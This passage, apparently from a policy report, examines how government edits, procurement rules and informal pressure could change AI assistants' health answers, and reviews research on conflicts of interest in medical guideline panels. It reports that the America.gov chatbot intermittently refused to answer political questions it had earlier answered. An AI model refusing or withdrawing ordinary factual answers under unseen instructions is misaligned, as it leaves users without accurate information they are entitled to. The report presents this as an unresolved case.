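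The department has a stronger case on vaccines other than MMR, which researchers have studied less, but that gap has narrowed. In July 2025 a team that again included Hviid reported finding no sign, among about 1.2 million Danish children, that larger amounts of aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines, led to more autism. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, and the journal refused.

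Scientists and autism organisations overwhelmingly condemned the new text. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. But one researcher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. A developer that stopped using the CDC altogether would lose a lot of good material.

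Outside groups may have influenced the edit too. Peter McCullough, a physician, claimed that the CDC changed its page in response to a report on vaccines and autism that his foundation published on October 27, 2025. The physician and journalist Gounder quotes his claim in *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience* and notes that HHS did not respond to her request for comment. The timing fits his claim, but McCullough benefits from seeming influential, and Kennedy held these views long before the report came out.

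Nine months after the edit, President Trump blamed vaccines for a rise in autism as he ordered changes to childhood vaccination. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research, conducted out of public view, had not yet produced evidence of a link.

### Why source deference passes the change on

Source deference does not protect an assistant against an edit like this one, which can change its answers without the developer's staff deciding anything or even noticing. An assistant that searches the web can read the new text on the day it appears, and if its developer favours government sites, the CDC page will be among the first it reads. A grading rubric that awards points for agreeing with the CDC will start to penalise the answer it rewarded a week earlier. Later models will learn the new text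 in training.

The rule is weak because it ties trust to an institution's name, when people had trusted the institution because of how it worked. CDC specialists used to vet the page, but Kennedy's appointees bypassed them while keeping the same web address. Deferring to the CDC's outside vaccine advisers would not have avoided the problem, because Kennedy had replaced that whole committee in June 2025.

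This could also happen outside the United States. In January 2020, India's ministry for traditional medicine recommended a homeopathic remedy, Arsenicum album 30, as a possible preventive against the new coronavirus. Homeopaths dilute this remedy until it probably doesn't contain any molecules of the original substance. An assistant required to follow the national health authorities would have had to choose between the ministry's advice and the rest of the government's, or repeat both.

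There are good reasons for source deference. A developer's staff are mostly not epidemiologists, and a national agency knows more than they do on most questions. A fixed rule is also predictable, and it stops the developer from choosing whichever experts suit it. A company that overrides the CDC on autism makes itself the judge of medical evidence. Kennedy's supporters would object that nobody elected it, and they would have a fair point even though the company would be right about autism. It is harder to decide what a developer should do when an official page changes but the evidence hasn't, and the answer depends on the developer's safeguards.

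A changed answer could affect many people. KFF, a health policy organisation, reported in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) that 63% of adults polled that April had heard the claim that scientists had proved that MMR vaccines cause autism. Most people were unsure whether the claim was true. People who are unsure are the most likely to ask an assistant, and an answer that followed the new CDC text would probably leave them even less sure.

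There is little evidence on whether assistants followed the CDC, but what exists is encouraging. In October 2026 a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the measles vaccine. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination. It also answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, which departed from the CDC's new position. It cited the CDC for the two-dose schedule, where the agency's advice matched the research.

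The centre also asked for help in refusing the vaccine. ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history to the appointment and offered to go through the evidence. It did not supply arguments against vaccination, but it did find a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children. Ross calls the test informal, and it covered only one assistant. A better test would put the same questions to several assistants many times, with web search on and off, and compare the answers with ones collected before November 2025. If the answers had changed only with search on, the page would be the cause, but if they had also changed with search off, a newer model or changed instructions would be more likely.

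### Terms for government purchases

A government can also set conditions on the models it buys. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's *Current Administration Executive Actions*, President Trump issued the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

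The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their rules. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. At a minimum, they must obtain from the vendor an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some uses, agencies can ask for more, including details of training, system prompts and test results. They should not demand a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If a vendor breaks the terms and will not correct the problem, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

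There is a reasonable case for these rules. The government, like any customer, may decide what to buy, and taxpayers have an interest in whether a model used by civil servants has a hidden slant. The order cites a real failure: an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. Most doctors would accept the truth-seeking principle. The administration also let vendors comply largely through disclosure, which avoided the much worse option of having officials grade individual answers. If agencies published what vendors send them, outsiders could learn a lot about content policies.

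Critics worry most about who decides what counts as ideology. The order's definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Black women in the United States die of pregnancy-related causes about three times as often as white women, and one explanation in the medical literature is that clinicians treat them differently. A developer that wants federal contracts now has a reason to leave that explanation out of an answer, regardless of the evidence for it. Vague terms encourage this caution because a company is more likely to lose a contract for saying too much than for saying too little. Developers also tend to train one model for many customers, so a change made for a federal buyer could reach the public. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok* notes that experts have worried the order could chill free speech.

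The truth-seeking principle could also cause problems when combined with an edited official page. HHS holds that the evidence on vaccines and autism is incomplete. An official who agreed could complain that a model that flatly rules out a link fails to acknowledge uncertainty, and could cite the CDC as proof. This example is hypothetical, but it could happen without changing either document.

Direct revenue from federal contracts may not be the main incentive. Nextgov/FCW, which covers government technology, reports that agencies can have Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, for 42 cents each until March 2027. That is too little to give a company a reason to change its health policy. But agencies that adopt a model cheaply may pay more later, and defence contracts are already worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

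After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary also moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, while litigation continued. Although the dispute had nothing to do with health, it showed every developer that the government might respond to a disagreement about one rule by cutting off far more than one contract.

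### Informal pressure and the pandemic rules

During the COVID-19 pandemic, social media companies tried source deference on a very large scale. In May 2020 YouTube banned medical misinformation about the disease, which it defined as content that contradicted local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO). Facebook consulted the WHO and other health bodies and kept a list of false claims it would remove. Much of what these companies took down was plainly false and dangerous, such as claims that vaccines contain tracking chips. Their managers faced a fast-moving epidemic and had little medical expertise.

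The complaint that these rules suppressed legitimate dissent is nonetheless well founded. The authorities were sometimes wrong, and sometimes disagreed with one another. In March 2020 the WHO announced as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it did not clearly accept airborne spread until 2021. The CDC recommended cloth masks for the public two months before the WHO did, so YouTube's two authorities contradicted each other in the meantime. In February 2021 Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made. It lifted the ban in May, when the US government was investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. The ban had made the claim harder to discuss without settling whether it was true.

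Companies also acted against people with obvious expertise. In 2021 YouTube removed a video of a public discussion between Florida's governor and several scientists, including Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, over statements about masks for children. The value of masks for young children was debatable, and WHO advice for that age group was more cautious than American advice. Later that year Facebook attached a fact-check warning to an investigation in *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, about poor practices at a contractor in Pfizer's vaccine trial. The journal's editors protested that the fact-checkers had identified no factual error.

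When a company removes dissent, readers see agreement and may mistake it for evidence, and other scientists learn to keep quiet. An authority that is wrong then hears less from the people who could correct it. If it later changes its mind, the people it silenced have good reason to distrust its next announcement, even when it is right. Kennedy lost his Instagram account in 2021 over false claims about vaccines, and Bhattacharya has since become director of the US National Institutes of Health. A rule of deferring to federal health officials would have worked against both men in 2021 but would now mean deferring to them.

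Missouri, Louisiana and five individuals, including Bhattacharya, argued that officials had forced the companies to adopt these rules. White House staff had complained to Facebook for months about vaccine posts. In July 2021 President Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and days later an aide said that the administration was reviewing the companies' legal protection for what users post. Facebook staff also asked the CDC whether particular claims were false and could cause harm, and used its replies to decide what to remove. A federal appeals court found that the White House had probably coerced the platforms, and that the CDC had at least encouraged them so strongly that their decisions counted as the government's.

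In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, without ruling on whether the officials had broken the law. Justice Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not linked specific restrictions on their posts to specific acts by officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun to do so before many of the contacts took place. Even the plaintiff with the best evidence, the Louisiana activist Jill Hines, had faced restrictions before most of the messages she blamed. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought her evidence was enough and that the majority had failed to address a serious threat to free speech.

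The ruling did not clear the officials. In another case that term, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, all nine justices agreed that a government official may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech for the government. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, told Congress in an August 2024 letter that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured his staff and that he regretted not speaking out. He added that the decisions had been the company's own. He had reasons to please the Republicans who received the letter, but the emails released in the lawsuit support his account of the pressure.

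Informal pressure on an AI developer would be even harder to challenge in court than pressure on a platform. Hines and Bhattacharya could point to posts that a platform had restricted. If a minister persuades a developer to soften an answer about a vaccine, no post is restricted and users never learn what the model would otherwise have written, so there may be no plaintiff unless someone leaks the request.

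Some officials have made public demands of AI companies. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, whose office had brought the case against Biden's officials, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive business practices. In December 2025 more than 40 attorneys general from both parties sent AI companies a public letter about flattering and delusional answers that had harmed vulnerable users, and asked for independent audits. Missouri's demand concerned an opinion about a politician, whereas the letter concerned injuries to users and could well have made the answers better.

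India's government went further in 2024. After Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist, a minister accused the company of breaking Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. On March 1 the technology ministry advised companies to get official permission before offering "unreliable" models to the public. It dropped that requirement two weeks later, after start-ups protested, and lawyers doubted that the advice had ever been binding. Meanwhile, Google had stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections in India, but it applied similar limits in other countries, so the minister may not have been the cause. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because of similar uncertainty about causation.

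Companies can also seek a government's favour before anyone threatens them. ABC News' *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of a September 2026 summit of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement. Sponsors paid up to $300,000, and many got speaking slots on panels with senior health officials. Robert Malone, who recently served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called it "classic pay-to-play". Sponsorship is not evidence that either company changed an answer, and companies in regulated industries routinely pay for access.

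At the summit, Kennedy said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check what doctors tell them. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel replied that AI draws on the medical literature and so delivers the expertise Kennedy distrusts. "He wants AI to mimic what he says", Emanuel said. An HHS spokeswoman answered that the aim was to help people understand their own health data and make better decisions with their doctors. If Emanuel is right about the models, their answers on vaccines will disappoint Kennedy, and the sponsors will risk displeasing him.

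### Assistants on government websites

In February 2026 the Trump administration's website for its new dietary guidelines, realfood.gov, invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". The link led to xAI's ordinary public chatbot. After Nextgov/FCW asked about it, the site's wording changed from "Grok" to "AI", but the link still led to Grok. A White House official said people could use any model they liked and that Grok was an approved government tool. The administration did not say why it had chosen Grok, whether it had a contract for the placement, or what would keep the answers accurate.

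Visitors could ask only a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up, and paid plans cost up to $300 a month. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, objected that the link "trades on public trust in the government" to win customers for Musk. The government health page thus linked to a commercial product without the label that ChatGPT must put on an advertisement.

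Grok also looks like an odd choice on quality. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes a study in which Tiller and colleagues tested five chatbots on subjects prone to misinformation, including nutrition and vaccines. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, and Grok had the largest share of the highly problematic ones, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open*. The team collected the answers in February 2025, a year before the link appeared, so visitors to realfood.gov were probably using a better model than the one tested.

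A government that links to someone else's chatbot lends it authority without gaining control of its answers. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* quotes Grok as accepting the government's guidelines on added sugar but stating that their emphasis on saturated fat and animal protein "contradicts longstanding evidence".

The administration has more control over America.gov, which it launched on September 29, 2026. The site's chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok and promises "simple answers only from official government sources", which is source deference in its purest form. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, points out that the health sources include agencies that Kennedy runs. She asked the chatbot 37 questions for CBS, on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got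 some right and some wrong. One tester's questions in the first days can't establish an error rate. A wrong answer could also come from the model misreading an accurate page or correctly repeating an inaccurate one, and those faults need different fixes.

In the chatbot's first days, the official-sources rule embarrassed the president more than it helped him. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) lists examples. Trump said in August that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. The chatbot answered that the country has no such requirement, that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians, and that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than diseases covered. It also found no official data to support his claim that Americans pay the lowest drug prices in the world. Old statistics and guidance stay on government servers whatever a president says in a speech. The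 rule therefore gives some protection against politicians' false statements, but none if they have the official page rewritten, as Kennedy did with the page on autism.

The chatbot then stopped giving some of these answers. According to Legum, it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it that afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. On Tuesday it also said that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 election, but on Wednesday it declined to discuss the subject. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it still contradicted Trump about inflation the same day. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Lotz's colleagues in different places got different replies to the same questions on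 Wednesday morning, and that by the afternoon she was getting the original answers again.

Staff may have added an instruction and then withdrawn it. A former government technology official told Lotz that there are also innocent explanations. The model may treat a question as borderline political, and then answer or refuse it by chance. Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The episode does not meet the four-part test for capture because the refusals did not last. None of the reported refusals concerned health, but an instruction to avoid politics could easily lead the assistant to refuse a question about vaccines, on which the president and the health secretary have taken sides.

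Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the government has not published the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot told Lotz it could not share them. Under the "woke AI" order, companies can show that their models are neutral by disclosing the system prompts to the agencies buying the models. Anthropic already publishes its prompts for Claude's consumer apps. The administration could do the same for America.gov at almost no cost.

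This will matter more in 2027, when the administration plans to let people complete forms and applications through America.gov, including enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration*, a law firm's summary, notes that users will sign in with the government's existing login system. A retired person who enrols in Medicare through the site, and asks there whether to get a flu shot, will have a less obvious alternative than someone who distrusts ChatGPT and can switch to Claude.

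## Do conflicts of interest change what expert panels recommend?

When an AI assistant tells a retired person to get a flu shot, the advice often comes from a guideline panel, a group of experts that turns medical evidence into recommendations. Many of these experts take fees or research money from companies whose products they judge. Since the late 1990s, researchers have compared the recommendations of people with and without such ties. Nobody appears to have done the same for the people who write rules for AI models, so the medical studies are the best available guide to how outside money might affect them.

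### From evidence to a recommendation

A panel first sets a question that specifies the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with, and the outcomes to judge it by. Researchers then carry out a systematic review, searching for every relevant study by a stated method and summarising the results. Many panels then use a system called GRADE to rate how far they can trust those results. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) reports that more than 110 organisations endorse GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then checks for bias in the studies, imprecise estimates, results that disagree, patients or outcomes that don't match the question, and signs that some results went unpublished.

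Finally, the panel recommends for or against the treatment, either strongly or weakly. A strong recommendation means that almost every well-informed patient would make the same choice, while a weak one means that most would but a minority with different priorities would not.

Sometimes the evidence leaves little to decide. In four trials of baricitinib for severe COVID-19, with 10,815 patients, about 110 in every 1,000 died with the drug and 130 without it. The World Health Organization's panel rated that finding as high certainty. More often, panel members have to use judgement, starting well before they vote. They may accept a laboratory measurement as a substitute for how long patients live or how well they feel. They may leave out a harm, as Britain's Intensive Care Society did when it recommended a procedure for patients on ventilators without mentioning its complications. They also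 have to decide how much bleeding is acceptable to avoid one stroke, and there is no formula for that. Lima and colleagues treat a strong recommendation on weak evidence as a warning sign, except in cases such as life-threatening illness.

*Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* (Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues, 2023) describes the votes on a Japanese guideline for gout and high uric acid. One question was whether to give drugs that lower uric acid to people who also had high blood pressure. The panel rated the evidence as very weak. Of the 18 members entitled to vote, 14 voted for a weak recommendation against the drugs, two for a strong recommendation against them and two for a weak recommendation in favour. All 18 had the same systematic review, so their votes differed because they weighed it differently.

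### How common are financial ties?

Ties to industry are common in medicine. Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, report that 57% of American physicians received at least one payment from industry between 2013 and 2022. The share ranged from 36% of general practitioners to 74% of haematologists and oncologists. Most specialists who could sit on a cancer panel have therefore received something from industry, even if it was only a meal.

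Reported rates of conflicts of interest on guideline panels vary widely. Lima and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which 45% of guidelines reported a financial conflict. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 53% of authors had ties, most of them undeclared. *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Murayama, 2023) found that all 27 authors of Japan's 2020 rheumatoid arthritis guideline had received personal payments from drug companies. The payments totaled $3.7 million over five years, with a median of about $100,000 per author.

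The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, takes advice from committees of outside experts. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies of these committees in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*. Voting members had conflicts at 15% to more than 70% of meetings, depending on the study, and several studies suggested a decline after Congress tightened the rules in 2007. These counts can miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to lay members who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund.

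### The 2020 Cochrane review

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies from 1998 to 2019 that compared authors with and without conflicts of interest. The studies covered 106 guidelines, 1,809 advisory committee reports, 340 opinion pieces such as editorials, and 497 narrative reviews, which summarise a field without a systematic search. They published the review in *The BMJ* and through Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.

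All the comparisons were observational. In a typical study, researchers took a set of existing documents, sorted them by whether their authors had financial ties, and counted how many in each group favoured the drug or device. For committee reports, they compared meetings where at least one member had a conflict with meetings where nobody did. Nejstgaard's team pooled the studies that had comparable figures, giving more weight to the more precise ones and allowing for real differences between studies. The last column of the table shows how many conflicted documents a person would have to read, instead of unconflicted ones, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

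| Type of document | Documents pooled | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Documents per extra favourable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 8.3 |
| All four types together | all of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 7.1 |

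The risk ratio of 1.26 for guidelines means that conflicted panels favoured the product 1.26 times as often as unconflicted ones. If half of unconflicted guidelines favour a drug, about 63% of conflicted ones would (0.50 × 1.26), or roughly 47% to 85% across the interval. If ties caused the whole gap between 50% and 63%, they would account for 13 of every 63 favourable recommendations from conflicted panels, or about one in five, and a doctor reading the guidelines could not tell which ones.

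The 95% interval includes no effect and a slight tendency for conflicted panels to be stricter on drugs, but it also includes a gap of 35 percentage points, which would be alarming. It excludes a doubling, and it excludes conflicted panels being much stricter than the rest. If ties made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

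The starting figure of one half is only an illustration. The review's results imply that about 42% of the unconflicted guidelines were favourable, compared with 53% of the conflicted ones. The ratio can't apply to a drug that nearly everyone recommends, because 1.26 times 80% is already more than 100%.

The evidence looks firmer when the four types of document are combined, because the interval then lies entirely above 1. However, Nejstgaard's team had not planned that analysis, and the committee reports and narrative reviews dominate it because their results were more precise. The review's smallest and most precise estimate comes from a planned analysis of 17,816 individual votes by committee members, which gave a risk ratio of 1.14 with an interval of 1.07 to 1.21.

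The underlying studies were weak. Only one of the 21 met all of the team's quality criteria, and 15 compared documents that also differed in other ways, such as the drug or the patients. The certainty of the evidence was low or very low by GRADE's standards. However, the real gap may be larger than the measured one, because 11 studies relied entirely on the ties that authors had declared. Those studies would have counted authors with undeclared conflicts as unconflicted.

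Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines by authors without financial conflicts, and to read others with caution. Lima and colleagues consider the real influence of conflicts uncertain, because the confidence interval for guidelines includes a reduction in favourable recommendations. They are right about guidelines taken alone. But conflicts are associated with more favourable recommendations in all four types of document, and with more favourable individual votes, and it would be surprising if money affected every group except guideline authors.

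Later work has not narrowed the interval. Van Beersel Krejčíková's 2026 article, which shares two authors with the Cochrane review, still relies on that review for the link between payments and recommendations. Gentilini's team found mixed results on whether financial conflicts were associated with how FDA committee members voted. The association was much stronger among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in the product's favour, but these speakers chose to take part, so they are a poor guide to how a selected panel behaves.

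### Thirteen diabetes guidelines

*Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study to find no link between conflicts of interest and recommendations. The researchers examined 13 guidelines on drugs for type 2 diabetes. Two of the researchers, who did not know which guideline authors had financial ties, recorded which drugs each guideline recommended. The share of authors with ties ranged from none to 94%. On the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists panel, 21 of 23 authors had ties, and every company whose patented drugs the panel recommended had ties to at least one member.

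Neither the authors' conflicts of interest nor the chair's predicted whether a guideline recommended a drug. But American guidelines had about five times the odds of naming a specific drug that other guidelines had, and the odds fell by 16% with each additional author.

This result is weaker evidence against bias than it seems. Thirteen guidelines are too few to reveal a modest effect. The team also counted a drug as recommended if the panel considered it suitable for any group of patients, however restricted. A panel that made a company's drug its first choice scored the same as one that kept it as a last resort, even though the first would earn the company far more. The study also isn't independent of the Cochrane figure, because Nejstgaard's team evidently included these 13 guidelines among their 86.

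### Votes on American drug approvals

FDA committees are easier to study because each member's vote and declared interests are on record. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Earlier, smaller studies, including one the FDA commissioned in 2009, had found no significant link between ties and votes. Pham-Kanter found one after she separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

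Compared with members who had no ties, members with ties to the sponsor alone had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from members with none. Odds ratios make such gaps look larger than they are, and The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities. The chance of voting for the sponsor was 52% for committee members as a whole, 63% for those with ties to the sponsor alone, and 84% for those on advisory boards for the sponsor alone. In a later talk, reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, the researcher put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points.

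The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* also links owning part of the sponsor, or giving paid talks for it alone, to more favourable votes. Members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less favourable than members with no ties. Testing this many categories will produce some differences by chance, so the figure for advisory boards needs confirmation in new data. The general pattern is easier to believe, because someone paid by every company in a market has no obvious reason to prefer one of them.

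### Panels that decide who is ill

Some panels decide who counts as having a disease. Lowering the threshold for high blood pressure, for example, can create millions of new patients. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined 16 publications in which panels had changed the definition of a common condition in the United States. Ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None of the 16 included a rigorous assessment of the harm that wider definitions might do to people with mild or no symptoms.

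On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry, and the typical member with ties was connected to seven companies. On the panel that created the category of "pre-hypertension", Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had ties to eight of the 11 members.

These figures can't show that the ties caused the widening. Almost every panel had ties, so there was nothing to compare them with, and Moynihan's team draws no causal conclusion. On the one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 88% of members had ties. Panels also had medical reasons for their changes, such as evidence that people with slightly raised blood pressure later had more heart disease. The study is valuable mainly because it shows that the usual comparisons, which calculate a risk ratio for favourable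 recommendations, miss decisions that enlarge the market for every drug in a class.

### Did the money change the recommendation?

Companies choose whom to pay, and they have reason to choose specialists who already think well of their drugs. Such a specialist would have voted for approval without the fee. Pham-Kanter's results fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that fees sway votes. Fees from rival companies may cancel out, or a company may pick supporters of its drug for its own advisory board, while the experts whom every company hires are known for their skill and not for enthusiasm about any one drug. A panel of supporters will lean towards the drug whether or not they are paid, so asking them to give up their fees would not change their opinion.

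Panels with conflicted members may also review more promising drugs. When a field has several effective new treatments, companies hire more of its specialists and panels have more treatments worth recommending, so ties and favourable verdicts rise together even without bias. Some arithmetic on the FDA committees suggests that this happens. Suppose one member of a committee of 13 has a tie that makes a favourable vote 10 points more likely. That vote decides the outcome only if the other 12 split evenly, which would happen about 23% of the time if each were equally likely to vote either way. The tie would then change about 2% of outcomes, and a second conflicted member would roughly double that. Yet the Cochrane figures imply a gap of about 13 points between meetings with and without a conflicted member. Either the conflicted members persuaded many of their colleagues, or those meetings dealt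 with more promising drugs.

One way around this problem is to have both groups vote on the same question, as the Japanese gout panel did. Eight of its 26 members had received enough money to lose their vote on three questions about drugs that lower uric acid. Hisatome's team asked them to vote anyway, as an experiment, and they were no more favourable to the drugs than the other 18. On heart failure, four of the eight recommended strongly against the drugs, compared with two of the 18. The comparison is clean but very small, and the eight knew their votes would not count and that researchers would analyse them. Hisatome's team admits the eight may have voted strictly to avoid suspicion. Three of the team's ten authors also report payments from drug companies.

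A favourable recommendation may also be correct. The studies measure how often panels favour a product, not how often they are wrong, and members without conflicts could be too sceptical. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, tried to measure accuracy by comparing about 5,700 votes with the FDA's final decisions and with stock market reactions. They found almost no evidence that conflicts affected votes. If anything, members with conflicts were less inclined to recommend approval, and they were around 40% less likely to disagree when the FDA approved a drug. They conclude that excluding such members may deprive committees of expertise.

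The FDA's decision is a poor standard for correct votes, though the concern about expertise is reasonable. The agency hears from the committee before it decides, so the votes can affect the decision they are measured against. A member who voted for every drug would also never disagree with an approval. Investors try to predict what the FDA will do, not whether a drug is good for patients. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers, which is the kind of tie the report examines but doesn't make its analysis wrong.

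Most evidence that payments change behaviour comes from studies of prescribing, where researchers can follow the same doctors over time. The Incidental Economist describes a study of doctors who attended all-expenses-paid symposia on two new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said the trip would not influence them, but their prescriptions of the drugs nearly tripled, far more than the national increase. The doctors also heard lectures about the drugs, so information may explain part of the rise. Guideline authors are similarly confident in their own impartiality. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which 7% thought their own ties had influenced their recommendations and 19% thought their colleagues' ties had.

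Financial ties probably push some recommendations in favour of the companies that pay, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The observed gap probably reflects a mix of real influence, companies choosing experts who are already sympathetic, and differences between drugs. Separating these would require a study that followed the same experts, on comparable questions, before and after they began to receive payments.

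### Interests other than money

Experts can also be attached to a theory, a speciality or a cause. The Cochrane review found only one study of how such interests relate to guidelines, covering 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening 2.10 times as often as panels without one (confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Lima and colleagues note that, in the same research, recommendations for routine screening were also associated with how much the lead author had recently published on breast cancer. The radiologists' interest is also financial, because they earn part of their income from screening.

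Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues describe a dispute over EXCEL, a trial that compared stents, which cardiologists insert, with bypass surgery. After five years the main combined outcome was similar in both groups, but more patients had died in the stent group. The draft article played this down, and the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned over it. Europe's association of heart surgeons later withdrew from a joint guideline with the cardiologists. Loyalty to a speciality probably played a part, but money may have too, because the maker of the stents had sponsored the trial and employed some of the authors.

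Experts disagree about whether these attachments should count as conflicts of interest at all. Supporters of counting them argue that fame, promotion and being proved right can motivate a researcher as strongly as a fee. Norris's 2011 review mentions a suggestion that such interests may matter more than money in guidelines, although it found no study that had tested this. Opponents reply that every competent expert has views and a profession. They argue that a surgeon can refuse a fee but can't stop being a surgeon, so a panel can remove that interest only by excluding the surgeon. The National Academies' report for the FDA, *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, took a middle course by treating "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflict.

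The objection is convincing against a broad definition that treats every firm opinion as a conflict, but less so when a person has something particular to lose from one recommendation, such as a researcher judging the screening method she is known for. Disclosure is also patchy. Van Beersel Krejčíková's team cites a study of 200 clinical trials in which 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed any other kind.

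Removing everyone with industry money would not make a panel neutral either. *The path for medical associations to sponsor trustworthy guidelines* lists several other sources of bias, including health funders' concern about whether they can afford a new treatment. A panel of government and insurance doctors might have no ties to drug companies and still be biased against an expensive drug that works.

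### From medical panels to the people who write AI rules

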